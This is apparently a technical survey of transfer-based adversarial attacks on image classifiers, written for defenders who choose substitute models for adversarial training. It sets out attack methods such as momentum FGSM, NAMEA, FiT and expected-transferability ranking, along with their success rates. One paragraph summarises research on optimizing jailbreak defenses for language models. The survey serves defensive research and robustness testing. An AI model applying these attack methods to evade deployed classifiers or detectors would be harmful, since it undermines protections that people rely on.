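The release clearly contributed to the fall from 95.3% to 77.3%, as did the different images and attacks used in the two rounds. TSAIL also won both attack tracks. Its untargeted attack computed gradients on eight networks at once, including all three ensemble-trained networks in the table of ImageNet results, so it was a white-box attack against the released network.

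The winning attack added momentum to iterated FGSM:

$$g^{t+1} = \mu g^{t} + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g^{t+1})$$

Each step follows g, a running total of past gradients, rather than the latest gradient alone. The factor μ sets how much of the old total carries over, and TSAIL used 1.0, which keeps all of it. Using the running total steadies the direction of the attack and makes it less likely to exploit quirks of the models used to compute the gradients. The attack fooled the defenses 78.2% of the time on average, compared with 34.6% for the FGSM baseline. Most later transfer attacks build on this method.

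TSAIL's defense also learned from adversarial examples crafted on other models. The team altered 20,000 ImageNet photographs using FGSM and iterated FGSM on many models and combinations of models, then trained a separate network, the denoiser, to predict the alteration. Subtracting the prediction gives a cleaned image, which goes to the classifier. Training minimized the difference between the classifier's internal features for the cleaned image and those for the original photograph, rather than the difference between their pixels.

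The rankings in the table also depend heavily on the measure. The winner did poorly against its worst attack, and the entry with the best worst-case result ranked 24th on average. That entry and the runner-up both added randomness to the released network, which makes its gradients less useful to an attacker.

### How the 2017 networks fare against current attacks

Stronger attacks have since made the 2017 error rates out of date. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) combined four undefended networks and fooled the three ensemble-trained networks 91.3%, 90.1% and 86.6% of the time, without using the gradients of those three.

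Guo, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation*, show how much of this progress comes from the attack rather than the substitute. They crafted examples on a single undefended Inception v3 with ε = 16/255. An older attack, which randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation, fooled the Inception v3 trained with two substitutes 18.5% of the time. Their attack averages the gradient over the image and six blurred and shrunken versions of it. Combined with another attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, it succeeded 84.9% of the time. Adding Inception v4 as a second substitute raised the rate to 92.5%. TSAIL's denoiser was fooled about as often, at 90.8%.

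Even a limit half as large now produces more errors than Tramèr and colleagues saw in 2017. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, used ε = 8/255 and four small substitutes: two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. These two kinds of network tend to rely on different parts of an image. The attack, called NAMEA, therefore combines gradients from the regions that each substitute relies on with gradients from the regions it ignores. Zou and colleagues compared it with a simpler attack that averages the substitutes' predictions:

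| Network under attack | Averaging attack | NAMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Eight undefended convolutional networks, average | 63.5% | 83.7% |
| Inception v3, own examples only | 75.1% | 83.7% |
| Inception v3, two substitutes | 49.3% | 66.2% |
| Inception v3, three substitutes | 48.9% | 66.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two substitutes | 56.3% | 68.9% |

These attack success rates were measured on different images from those used in 2017, so they can safely be compared only with each other. The pattern is largely the same as in 2017. The Inception v3 trained on its own examples is no more robust than undefended networks. Training with two fixed substitutes lowers the success rate by 17.5 points under NAMEA and by 25.8 points under the averaging attack. Adding a third substitute still makes almost no difference. Across the seven attacks that Zou and colleagues tried, the version with three substitutes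 was never more than 0.4 points better than the version with two, and under one attack it was 4.4 points worse. On this evidence, ensemble adversarial training still gives real protection, but far too little, and its robustness stopped improving at two substitutes.

The limits of the 2017 training data probably explain much of the decline. The substitutes were convolutional networks and the attack took one step, so current iterated attacks, some of which craft examples partly on transformers, produce examples unlike any that the targets learned from. TSAIL's denoiser has the same problem, even though its training examples included iterated attacks. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, examples crafted on ResNet-50 fooled the denoiser 5.9% of the time with iterated FGSM and 98.1% of the time with OPS, the strongest attack tested, which averages over random transformations and perturbations.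 A network with adversarial training was fooled more often by iterated FGSM (39.7%) but less often by OPS (60.9%).

### ATTA: earlier versions of the target as substitutes

One-step examples take little compute to make, and later methods tried to get more robustness from them. Tramèr and colleagues had used domain adaptation only for their theorem. *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation* (2018) built it into the training. It reports better robustness than competing methods across various attacks.

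Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, used earlier versions of the network being trained as substitutes. Their method, ATTA, speeds up online adversarial training by reusing adversarial examples from earlier epochs (passes through the training data). The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes an unrelated attack with the same abbreviation. Ordinary training of their CIFAR-10 network took Zheng, Zhang and colleagues 55 minutes. Adversarial training with ten-step PGD took 2,027 minutes, of which 1,813 were for crafting the examples.

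This works only if examples made for one epoch's network still fool the next. To test this, Zheng and colleagues saved the target's three previous versions and trained three separate networks in the same way from different random seeds. They crafted examples on each of the six and divided the number of errors the examples caused in the target by the number they caused in the source. They did the same for the loss. Both ratios were above 0.93 for all three earlier versions, and lower for the separately trained networks. These ratios are not transfer rates, because they are relative to the source. If only half of the examples fool the source, a ratio of 0.93 means that slightly less than half fool the target.

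Reused examples can also become stronger over time. On CIFAR-10, taking one gradient step per epoch for ten epochs produced as high a loss as about 12 PGD steps on a single network. On handwritten digits, one step per epoch for 40 epochs matched 35 PGD steps.

ATTA applies this to every training image:

1. Start with the clean image plus a small random change, and store the result.
2. In each epoch, load the stored version and apply the usual random flip and crop.
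3. Take k gradient steps against the current network, and clip the result so that it stays within ε of the clean image.
4. Train the network on the result.
5. Undo the flip and crop, and store the altered image for the next epoch.
6. Every few epochs, discard the stored changes and start again from the clean image.

Step 5 matters because the next epoch will crop the image differently, so a change stored without correction would be applied to the wrong pixels. With one gradient step per epoch, leaving out this correction lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 50.96% to 42.55%. Removing the flips and crops also avoids the mismatch, but accuracy was then 41.64%. Step 6 discards changes stored early in training, when the network is still changing quickly. Zheng and colleagues reset them every ten epochs on CIFAR-10 and never on handwritten digits.

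ATTA's examples are neither static nor fully online, because they combine steps computed on past networks with steps computed on the current one. With one step per epoch on CIFAR-10, the current network determines a step of 0.015, while ε is 0.031. Distorting its gradient therefore spoils only part of the attack. This partial decoupling may help explain why one-step ATTA does so much better than ordinary one-step training:

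| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Accuracy under 100-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, one step | 93.18% | 22.30% | 21.63% | 435 |
| Online, ten steps | 87.49% | 47.07% | 46.77% | 2,027 |
| ATTA, one step | 85.71% | 50.96% | 48.18% | 134 |
| ATTA, ten steps | 83.80% | 54.33% | 52.60% | 690 |

One-step ATTA was 15 times faster than ten-step online training and more robust, but its clean accuracy was 1.8 points lower. A factor of roughly three in that speedup probably comes from shorter training rather than from reusing examples. Ten-step ATTA took about a third as long as ten-step online training, although both compute the same number of attack gradients per image in each epoch. Zheng and colleagues trained ATTA for only 40 epochs and used the recommended settings for the other methods. They suggest that stronger examples make the network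 converge faster.

The gain in robustness also shrank under stronger attacks. One-step ATTA led ten-step online training by 3.9 points under 20-step PGD but by only 1.4 points under 100-step PGD. The TRADES training method adds a penalty for differences between a network's outputs on clean and adversarial versions of an image. With TRADES, one-step ATTA was ten times faster than ten-step online training but less robust (52.66% against 55.36% under 100-step PGD). On handwritten digits, one-step ATTA roughly matched 40-step online training under 40-step PGD (96.31% against 96.21%) and took 297 seconds instead of 3,933.

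On ImageNet, Zheng and colleagues used ε = 2/255, far below the 16/256 of the 2017 experiment. They compared ATTA with Free, a fast method that reuses gradients and perturbations within a batch instead of across epochs. Accuracy under 100-step PGD was almost the same (43.51% for ATTA and 43.40% for Free), but ATTA had lower clean accuracy (60.70% against 64.44%). ATTA took 97 hours on one consumer graphics card, and Free had taken about 50 hours on four data-center cards.

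## How candidate substitutes are ranked

The 2017 target models were trained on examples from two or three substitutes, but a defender today can download dozens of candidates from public libraries. Crafting examples on all of them takes time, and many would add little, so it helps to rank the candidates first. Most ranking methods are designed for attackers, who have limited access to the target. Some steps in these methods are unnecessary for a defender, who also needs the ranking for a different purpose.

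### Measuring transfer on the target

The simplest method is to try every candidate. The defender takes a fixed set of clean images, runs the same attack with the same ε on each candidate, feeds the results to the target and counts the errors. Tramèr and colleagues did this for five ImageNet networks, using 10,000 test images and their one-step attack at ε = 16/256. Two of the targets make a useful comparison. Dashes mark cases where the source and the target are the same network:

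| Source of the examples | Error of undefended Inception v3 | Error of Inception v3 trained on its own examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 42.1% | 35.2% |
| Inception v3, undefended | – | 35.6% |
| Inception v3, own examples only | 36.4% | – |
| Inception ResNet v2, own examples only | 35.1% | 35.9% |

The sources rank clearly on the undefended target, mainly because the two ordinary sources cause at least 42.1% error and the two adversarially trained ones at most 36.4%. Both targets misclassify 22.0% of clean images. Above that baseline, the best source adds 21.8 points of error to the undefended target and the worst adds 13.1, while all four add between 13.2 and 14.3 points to the defended target. With 10,000 images, each error rate has a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way, so the four sources are nearly tied on the defended target.

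Top-5 error, which counts a mistake only if the correct label is missing from the network's five best guesses, gives similar results. The order stays the same for the undefended target. For the defended target, the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 moves from second place to first, at 14.5% compared with 13.0% to 13.6% for the others.

It therefore makes sense for a defender to rank the candidates again after each round of retraining, because adversarial training can remove some large differences between them and leave others. Against the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, the three ordinary sources were within 0.7 points of one another, but the adversarially trained Inception v3 was 4.6 points behind the weakest of them. A first pass can use fewer images. With 1,000 images, the margin of error is about three points, which is small enough to separate 43.8% from 35.1% but not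 from 42.1%.

Published robustness scores cannot replace this measurement. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong set of white-box attacks, and drew one network from each tenth of the list. The correlation between this accuracy and how well a network's examples transferred was between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack. Ten networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the result gives a defender no reason to start with either the most or the least robust candidates.

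### FiT: ranking by distortion

Success rate can mislead when some sources need larger changes than others before they are fooled. Suppose an attack enlarges the change until it fools the source. A robust source needs a large change, and a change that large, in any direction, will fool almost any weaker target. The robust source then has a high success rate even if its examples exploit none of the target's particular weaknesses. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) therefore ranks sources by distortion, the size of the change needed to fool the target. The results of Tramèr and colleagues largely avoid the problem because their one-step attack changes every pixel by the same amount for every source.

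Maho and colleagues use the source only to find a direction. They move the image along it until the target changes its answer, and record the distance as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. They then compare the average distance with two reference points for the same target. One is the smallest change that any of four white-box attacks finds. The other is the smallest that any of three black-box attacks finds when it sees only the target's labels and may send 2,000 queries. The score of source s against target t is

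$$T_{s,t} = \frac{\bar d_{\text{black-box}} - \bar d_{s}}{\bar d_{\text{black-box}} - \bar d_{\text{white-box}}}$$

where each $\bar d$ is an average over the test images. If the white-box attacks need an average change of 1 and the black-box attacks 9, a source that needs 5 scores 0.5. A source that needs 11 scores −0.25, which means that the attacker would do better to ignore it and query the target.

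Maho and colleagues calculated this score for every pair among 48 ImageNet networks, using 100 images that all 48 classified correctly. Negative scores were more common than positive ones. One small vision transformer transferred well to every target. DPN68b was always a bad source. For the selection tests, they excluded sources with the same type of architecture as the target, which left an average of 45 candidates.

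Measuring the score for 45 candidates takes many queries, so they designed a cheaper estimate for attackers, called FiT. It works separately for each image:

1. Send 200 ordinary images to the target and to every candidate. From the labels they return, calculate how similar each candidate is to the target, from 0 to 1.
2. Craft a direction for the image on each candidate.
3. Measure how far the image must move along that direction to fool each of the other candidates. Average these distances and take the reciprocal, so that a source whose small changes fool many models gets a high value.
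4. Multiply the similarity by the reciprocal and use the candidate with the highest product.

The table gives average scores for the random resize-and-pad attack:

| How the attacker chooses | One source | Three sources |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| By success rate | −0.21 | 0.53 |
| By similarity to the target | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| By distances on the other candidates | 0.38 | 0.62 |
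| By FiT | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Best possible choice | 0.52 | 0.72 |

With one source, choosing by success rate was worse than choosing at random, and the same was true for the other two attacks tested. With three sources, choosing by success rate beat random choice. Most of FiT's advantage comes from testing on the other candidates, which requires no queries to the target. Similarity adds only 0.02. In one case, against a small vision transformer, three sources chosen by FiT scored higher than 20 chosen at random (0.56 versus 0.47).

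FiT saves queries but not computing time. With 45 candidates, step 3 takes 44 distance measurements for each source and image, or 1,980 per image. A defender can measure the distances on the target itself, which takes only 45 measurements per image. The distortion score is therefore useful to a defender, but the query-saving shortcut is not.

That score also needs adjusting, because a few images that require large distortions can dominate the averages. For one image in the study, the best source needed a distortion of 5.6 and the worst needed 87.8. If ε is 16 brightness steps, a distortion of 87.8 is far over the limit, yet it adds about as much to the average as 16 images at 5.6. A defender who trains at a fixed ε can instead count the images that each source flips within that limit, and use the distances to break ties.

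### Expected transferability: ranking single examples

Testing on other candidates is also the basis of a method that ranks examples instead of sources. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, consider an attacker who may get only one attempt and can't query the target. They define the expected transferability of an adversarial example x′ with correct label y as the probability that it fools a model drawn at random from F, the set of all models that the target could be, given what the attacker knows:

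$$S(x') = \Pr_{f\sim F}\left[f(x') \neq y\right]$$

Nobody can test every model in F. The attacker instead crafts the example on one substitute and tests it on a few others, the set $F_0$. Simply counting how many of them it fools is too coarse. With three models there are only four possible scores, so thousands of examples can tie for first place. Levy and colleagues therefore use the probability $p_j$ that each model assigns to the correct label:

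$$S(x') \approx \frac{1}{|F_0|}\sum_{j=1}^{|F_0|}\left(1 - p_j(y \mid x')\right)$$

If three models assign probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 to the correct label, the example scores (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.7. The attacker sorts all the examples by this score and sends the top k.

The tests covered five types of architecture and four image datasets. One substitute supplied the examples and three others scored them. None of the four had the target's architecture, with one exception involving vision transformers. Of the ImageNet examples crafted with PGD on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, at ε = 4/255, 20.2% transferred to a Swin transformer. The transfer rate was 94.8% among the top-scoring 5% of examples, 87.9% among the top 10%, and 74.9% among the top 20%. An attacker who knew every outcome in advance would reach 100% at all three cutoffs.

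Scores from other models matter to the ranking. When Levy and colleagues instead ranked examples by the crafting model's own confidence or its sensitivity to noise, only 45 of 100 combinations of architectures gave a useful ranking, and then only for the single top example. The full method also fell short of a perfect ranking on a set of about 3,000 traffic signs. Only 1.7% of the examples crafted on DenseNet-121 fooled a vision transformer. Among the 5% that the method ranked highest, 20.0% did, while a perfect ranking would have reached 33.3%.

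Much of the rise comes from picking the right images. In another test, the attacker had to use a given image and could choose only among 27 altered versions of it, and the improvement was modest in many cases. A defender who trained only on top-scoring examples would probably use many images that almost any change can cause a model to misclassify, and few harder ones. To compare substitutes, the defender can craft examples on each from the same images and average each substitute's scores, so that the choice of images doesn't affect the ranking.

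The ranking is more directly useful for testing. Levy and colleagues recommend measuring a model's robustness on the examples a careful attacker would send, not on the average example. In the ImageNet case above, the attack succeeds 20.2% of the time across all examples, but 94.8% of the time when the attacker sends only the top-ranked 5%.

### How much depends on the random seed

Two networks with the same architecture and training data still differ, because training starts from random weights. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that this alone makes it practically impossible to predict whether a particular example will fool a particular target.

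One experiment used 102 VGG-19 networks, trained on CIFAR-10 identically except for their starting weights. Two served as substitutes and 100 as targets. Each of 100 test images was used to craft 100 adversarial examples on each substitute, with matching attack settings, so that every example from one substitute had a counterpart from the other. The experiment measured how often the two counterparts had the same outcome against a target.

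The outcomes matched in 80% of cases, mostly because both examples failed. When Katzir and Elovici left out examples that had fooled no target, agreement fell to 27%. For targeted transfer, where the target must also give the same wrong label as the substitute, it fell from 82% to 14%. Even two unrelated coin tosses agree half the time, so the 27% presumably covers only cases in which at least one of the two examples succeeded. If so, both succeeded in about 7% of all cases and only one in 20%.

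This test is harsh because its attack, HopSkipJump, produces examples very close to the substitute's decision boundary, where a small difference between two networks is enough to change the outcome. Examples that use the full ε are probably less sensitive to such differences. The objection also concerns single examples, while a ranking of substitutes depends on averages. If examples from two substitutes each fool the target on 20% of images, the substitutes deserve the same rank, even if the images are different.

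Some of Katzir and Elovici's own results suggest that transfer is partly predictable. In an experiment on handwritten digits, they measured how many of 100 targets each example fooled. This success rate had a standard deviation of 18 points over all examples but only 2 points, on average, among alterations of the same image. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 45 and 19 points. Success therefore depends heavily on which image the attacker starts from, which helps explain why Levy and colleagues could find examples that nearly always work.

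Another of their experiments casts more doubt on both FiT and expected transferability. Digit examples crafted on a convolutional network fooled other convolutional networks 8% of the time and random forests, which combine many decision trees, 74% of the time. An example's success against one kind of model correlated only weakly (0.24) with its success against the other. Scores from other candidates are therefore of little use if those candidates are a different kind of model from the target.

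Seeds also affect average transfer rates. Levy and colleagues trained separate copies of ResNet-50 on the same ImageNet data and attacked one with PGD at ε = 1/255. The examples fooled that copy 98% of the time but another copy only about 20% of the time. Crafting examples on several copies at once makes transfer depend less on any one seed. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), examples crafted on a single copy trained with a different seed still transferred to the target, and using more copies raised the transfer rate almost to that of a direct attack.

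A defender who trains the candidates can train each with two or three seeds to see how much its transfer rate varies. If one candidate's transfer rate is 40% and another's is 37%, but retraining the first with a new seed changes its rate by five points, the two are tied. Public networks often come as a single trained copy, so small gaps between them deserve little weight.

### Choosing a set instead of a single source

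An attacker knows the source model but has to guess how the target will behave, so it makes sense to look for one source, or a few, whose examples fool as many models as possible. Defenders have to guess which sources attackers will use against a target they know, so the best substitutes for training are the ones that together cover those sources, even if others are stronger individually.

Suppose adversarial examples from substitute A fool the target on 40 of 100 images and those from B on 38, but 36 of these images are the same. Examples from C fool it on only 20 images, but 15 of those are images where A's examples fail. Ranking the substitutes individually puts A and B first, although together they fool the target on only 42 images, compared with 55 for A and C. A simple procedure is to start with the strongest candidate and then repeatedly add the one that fools the target on the most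 additional images.

Counting images is only a rough guide, because a target that has learned to resist A's version of an image may still fail on C's version. It is more reliable to retrain the target on A's examples and then rank the remaining candidates against it, though this takes a training run for each substitute. If a candidate's examples still fool the retrained target, training on them can improve robustness further.

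The strength of the overlap argument depends on whether different sources fool the target on different images. In the study by Maho and colleagues, the best single source for a target was the best choice for only about 60% of images. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) provide larger-scale evidence in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, where they trained 60 detectors and attacked 2,000 manipulated images on each at ε = 8/255. Averaged over sources, the success rate against a detector was 7.21% with AutoAttack and 19.52% with an attack that randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image at each step. Choosing the most damaging source and attack for each image raised the rate to 64.48%.

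That figure excludes sources that share the target's architecture or were trained on all of its manipulated images, so near-copies of the target can't explain it. It is still an upper bound, because it assumes the attacker can choose from 60 to 80 combinations of source and attack for each image and knows which is best. But a defender who ranked sources by their averages would see mostly low numbers and could miss that the sources together fool the target on most images.

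Some attack methods already choose substitutes as a set, usually by avoiding similar models. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the directions of the models' gradients on a sample of images. It starts with the least similar pair and repeatedly adds a model that differs from those already chosen, until the set is large enough. *BlackboxBench* (2023) proposes comparing the distributions of perturbations that two models produce for the same clean images, and dropping a model that nearly duplicates another. A defender can use either method to remove near-copies before measuring transfer. The measurement is still necessary because the candidates' gradients and perturbations alone don't show whether the target is vulnerable to examples made with those candidates. For training, Sitawarin and colleagues take one public model from each group of similar ones.

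An attacker may also change substitutes during an attack. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, use four of 20 public models at a time and change them from one step to the next. Their attack transferred 8.5% better than existing attacks that used the same amount of computation. Such an attacker never has to pick a single best substitute, so a defender who prepares only for the top-ranked one may not be prepared for this attack.

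### Methods that start from the defender's side

Two recent methods select models for a defender, though neither selects substitutes for retraining. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes testing a target with some substitutes that are very similar to it and others that are very different, in the hope of covering more kinds of adversarial example. The tester measures similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA). Both networks process the same inputs, and for each network the tester calculates how similar its internal activations are for every pair of inputs. CKA compares the two resulting tables and gives a number from 0 to 1. The tester picks at least three substitutes, including at least one with a similarity of about 0.55 or more and one with about 0.35 or less. Cox and Bunzel suggest five or more substitutes for better coverage.

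The proposal includes no experiments, and the data behind its thresholds suggest they would be hard to meet. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared 20 convolutional networks and found CKA scores from only 0.32 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Both suggested thresholds are therefore two standard deviations from the mean, so many targets would have no candidate beyond them.

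Klause and Bunzel also found no attack whose success consistently tracked similarity across all the networks. A decision tree predicted transfer success with over 90% accuracy for some attacks, but the success rates of those attacks hardly varied. The Carlini–Wagner attacks, for instance, averaged 92% to 93% success with a standard deviation of 3 points, so always guessing the average would have been nearly as good. Choosing both similar and dissimilar substitutes is a reasonable way to get variety, but CKA is weak evidence about which substitutes will produce examples that fool the target.

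Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, come closer to what a defender needs because they score a whole set of models by how well defenses optimized on it protect a population of models. They study defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce output it should refuse. Each defense changes a model's prompt or context. Optimizing one for every model would take a lot of resources, so they look for a few models to optimize on.

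They sent the same prompts to 82 models from 24 providers, converted the responses into numerical vectors, and measured the distance between two models by how much their average responses differed. A clustering method called k-medoids then picks k models so that the total distance from every model to its nearest pick is as small as possible. Each model receives the defense optimized on its nearest pick, and the value of the set is the average reduction in attack success:

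$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\text{ASR}(t,\ \text{no defense}) - \text{ASR}(t,\ \text{defense from nearest pick})\right]$$

ASR is the attack success rate, and n is the number of models. Three selected substitutes were enough to cover the population, and using the nearest one worked 4.1% better than using a model from the same provider.

Helm and colleagues spread defenses over many targets. A defender who has one target and must cover many possible sources can adapt the selection step by treating the candidate substitutes as the population and defining the distance between two of them as the share of images on which only one fools the target. In the earlier example, the distance is 0.06 between A and B and 0.50 between A and C, so k-medoids with two picks would choose C and either A or B. This assumes the attacker is equally likely to choose any substitute, so a defender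 who expects some to be more popular should give them more weight.

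## Which properties of a substitute predict transfer

Measuring transfer shows which substitutes produce examples that fool the target, but it requires attacking every candidate and doesn't explain the result. Several properties of the models might predict transfer, including the direction of their gradients, the smoothness of their loss and their robustness. A defender who knew which properties matter could drop poor candidates early and anticipate how the ranking of substitutes would change after retraining.

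### Gradient alignment, gradient size and variability

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, define an example's transferability as the target's loss on it. For a small change, the loss rises almost linearly, so the increase is roughly the change multiplied by the target's gradient. Suppose ε limits the overall length of the change rather than the change to each coordinate. The best change on the substitute then follows the substitute's gradient, and the target's loss rises by

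$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon\,\|g\|_2\,R, \qquad R = \frac{\hat g^{\top} g}{\|\hat g\|_2\,\|g\|_2}$$

Here g is the gradient of the target's loss at the clean input, and ĝ is the gradient of the substitute's loss there. R is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between g and ĝ. A white-box attack has R = 1, so R is the fraction of the white-box increase that a transfer attack achieves. If the target's gradient has length 3 and ε is 0.5, a white-box attack raises the loss by 1.5, and a transfer attack from a substitute with R = 0.2 raises it by 0.3.

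With the usual limit on how much each coordinate can be perturbed, the attack uses only the signs of the substitute's gradient. If those signs match the target's on coordinates that hold 60% of the total absolute size of the target's gradient, and differ on the other 40%, the attack increases the target's loss by 60% − 40% = 20% as much as a white-box attack would.

The formula also contains the size of the target's gradient, ‖g‖. This affects how vulnerable the target is, but it can't be used to rank substitutes because it is the same for all of them. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient sizes across different learning algorithms, because a larger gradient doesn't make one kind of model more vulnerable than another.

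Their third quantity is the variability of the substitute's loss. If $\phi_D$ denotes the parameters a substitute learns from training set D, it is the variance over possible training sets:

$$V(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_D\left[L(\phi_D,x,y)^2\right] - \left(\mathbb{E}_D\left[L(\phi_D,x,y)\right]\right)^2$$

When V is high, an attack may exploit a feature of the loss that would disappear if the substitute were trained on different data, and the target is unlikely to share that feature. Measuring V requires training the substitute several times, so a defender who downloads trained models usually can't measure it.

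Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on Android malware and on handwritten 8s and 9s. For the digits, they used six kinds of classifier, each in a simple and a complex version, and trained substitutes and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images. Examples from better-aligned substitutes transferred better. The simpler versions were typically better substitutes because their loss varied less. They were also harder to attack as targets.

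The linear formula implies that no transfer attack can beat a white-box attack. That implication is false for targets that mask their gradients, such as the Inception v3 trained on its own one-step examples, so low alignment with such a target doesn't necessarily mean low transfer.

### Smoothness, and why a little robustness helps

The gradient at the clean image also becomes less informative as the attack moves away from it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, therefore combine alignment, which they call gradient similarity, with the smoothness of the substitute's loss. They measure smoothness as

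$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\lambda_{\max}\left(\nabla_x^2 L(\phi,x,y)\right)\right]$$

The expression inside the brackets is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. It measures how sharply the loss curves as the input changes, so a low σ means a smooth model. On a smooth substitute, the direction that raises the loss at the clean image still raises it farther from that image.

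Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability that an example fools both models. The bound rises with gradient similarity, the substitute's smoothness, the models' accuracy, and the attack's success on the substitute. It uses the gradient similarity on the image where the models' gradients are least similar, so it is more useful for identifying the relevant factors than for predicting transfer rates.

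Smoothness and similarity to the target explain why slight adversarial training can improve a substitute while heavy adversarial training makes it worse. If the loss is at a minimum at the clean image, the worst increase within a distance ε is about σε²/2, where σ is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian at that image. Adversarial training penalizes that increase, so it flattens the loss. In the experiments, as the perturbation limit used in training grew, smoothness improved quickly and then levelled off, while similarity to ordinary targets kept falling. Transfer therefore rose at first and then fell.

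Zhang and colleagues suggest that similarity falls because adversarial examples shift the training data away from the data the target learned from. To check this, they trained substitutes with other methods that change the data. CutMix pastes patches from one image into another and mixes their labels, and label smoothing makes the labels less certain. They also tried methods that leave the data unchanged. A Jacobian penalty discourages outputs that change quickly with the input, and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for parameters where small changes keep the loss low.

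The table shows how often PGD examples from each substitute fooled an ordinary VGG16. The substitutes were ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Substitute's training | CIFAR-10, ε = 4/255 | ImageNette, ε = 4/255 | ImageNette, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.3% | 11.2% | 61.7% |
| Heavy CutMix | 10.8% | 5.5% | 19.3% |
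| Heavy label smoothing | 28.0% | 6.1% | 20.0% |
| Adversarial | 50.3% | 14.7% | 96.5% |
| SAM | 64.3% | 22.8% | 91.4% |
| Jacobian penalty | 65.8% | 26.3% | 95.0% |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 70.1% | 32.7% | 96.7% |

Label smoothing made the substitutes smoother but reduced transfer, because similarity fell sharply. SAM made substitutes most similar to ordinary networks, the Jacobian penalty made them smoother than SAM did, and combining the two beat either alone. Adversarial training did not help against every target. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, it lowered the transfer rate to DenseNet-121 from 70.7% to 65.3%.

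Across all substitutes and both datasets, the correlation between similarity and attack success ranged from 0.59 to 0.92, depending on the target and ε. The correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.77 for smoothness and from −0.26 to 0.29 for the substitute's accuracy. Together, smoothness and similarity explained 69% to 92% of the variance in attack success. On CIFAR-10, similarity mattered less and smoothness more as ε grew, as expected if smoothness determines how far the initial direction stays useful.

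These correlations are strong, but each dataset had substitutes of only one architecture. They show which training methods make a good ResNet substitute, but may not help a defender choose between a ResNet and a transformer. A useful alignment can also look small. On CIFAR-10, the average alignment between an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG16 was 0.141. This is still far above chance, because the cosine between random directions in an image's 3,072 coordinates typically has a magnitude of about 0.02.

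A substitute more similar to the target can still produce examples that transfer less well. Zhang and colleagues attacked a VGG16 trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. A ResNet-18 also trained with Mixup had a similarity of 0.160 to this target, compared with 0.038 for an ordinary ResNet-18. But its examples succeeded 54.4% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the ordinary network's, probably because Mixup mostly made networks less smooth on CIFAR-10.

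### Do robust models make good substitutes?

Slight adversarial training is different from the heavy training behind today's most robust classifiers, and researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about using those classifiers as substitutes. *Defense That Attacks* reports that adversarially trained models produce more transferable examples. It describes training 36 architectures but uses only some of them to test transfer. Four small architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, were substitutes for 16 larger targets. The attack, MIG, accumulates gradients along a path from a black image to the input and adds momentum.

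Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, conclude that the substitute should match the target in robustness. For most of their attacks, they compared an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 substitute with a robust one. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* reaches the same conclusion from nine attacks on 78 CIFAR-10 targets and 85 ImageNet targets.

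The table shows how the average error rate or attack success rate changed, in percentage points, when the attacker replaced ordinary substitutes with robust ones. For the nine-attack study, the robust substitute is the one with median white-box robustness.

| Study | ε | Undefended targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Defense That Attacks*, ImageNet | 16/255 | +6.3 | +34.9 |
| *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | −50.6 | +6.5 |
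| The same study, ImageNet | 4/255 | −25.0 | +2.5 |
| Djilani and colleagues, ImageNet | 4/255 | −35.2 | +6.4 |

In all of the studies, adversarial examples from robust substitutes transfer better to robust targets. Only *Defense That Attacks* also finds an advantage against undefended targets, and it used the largest perturbation limit.

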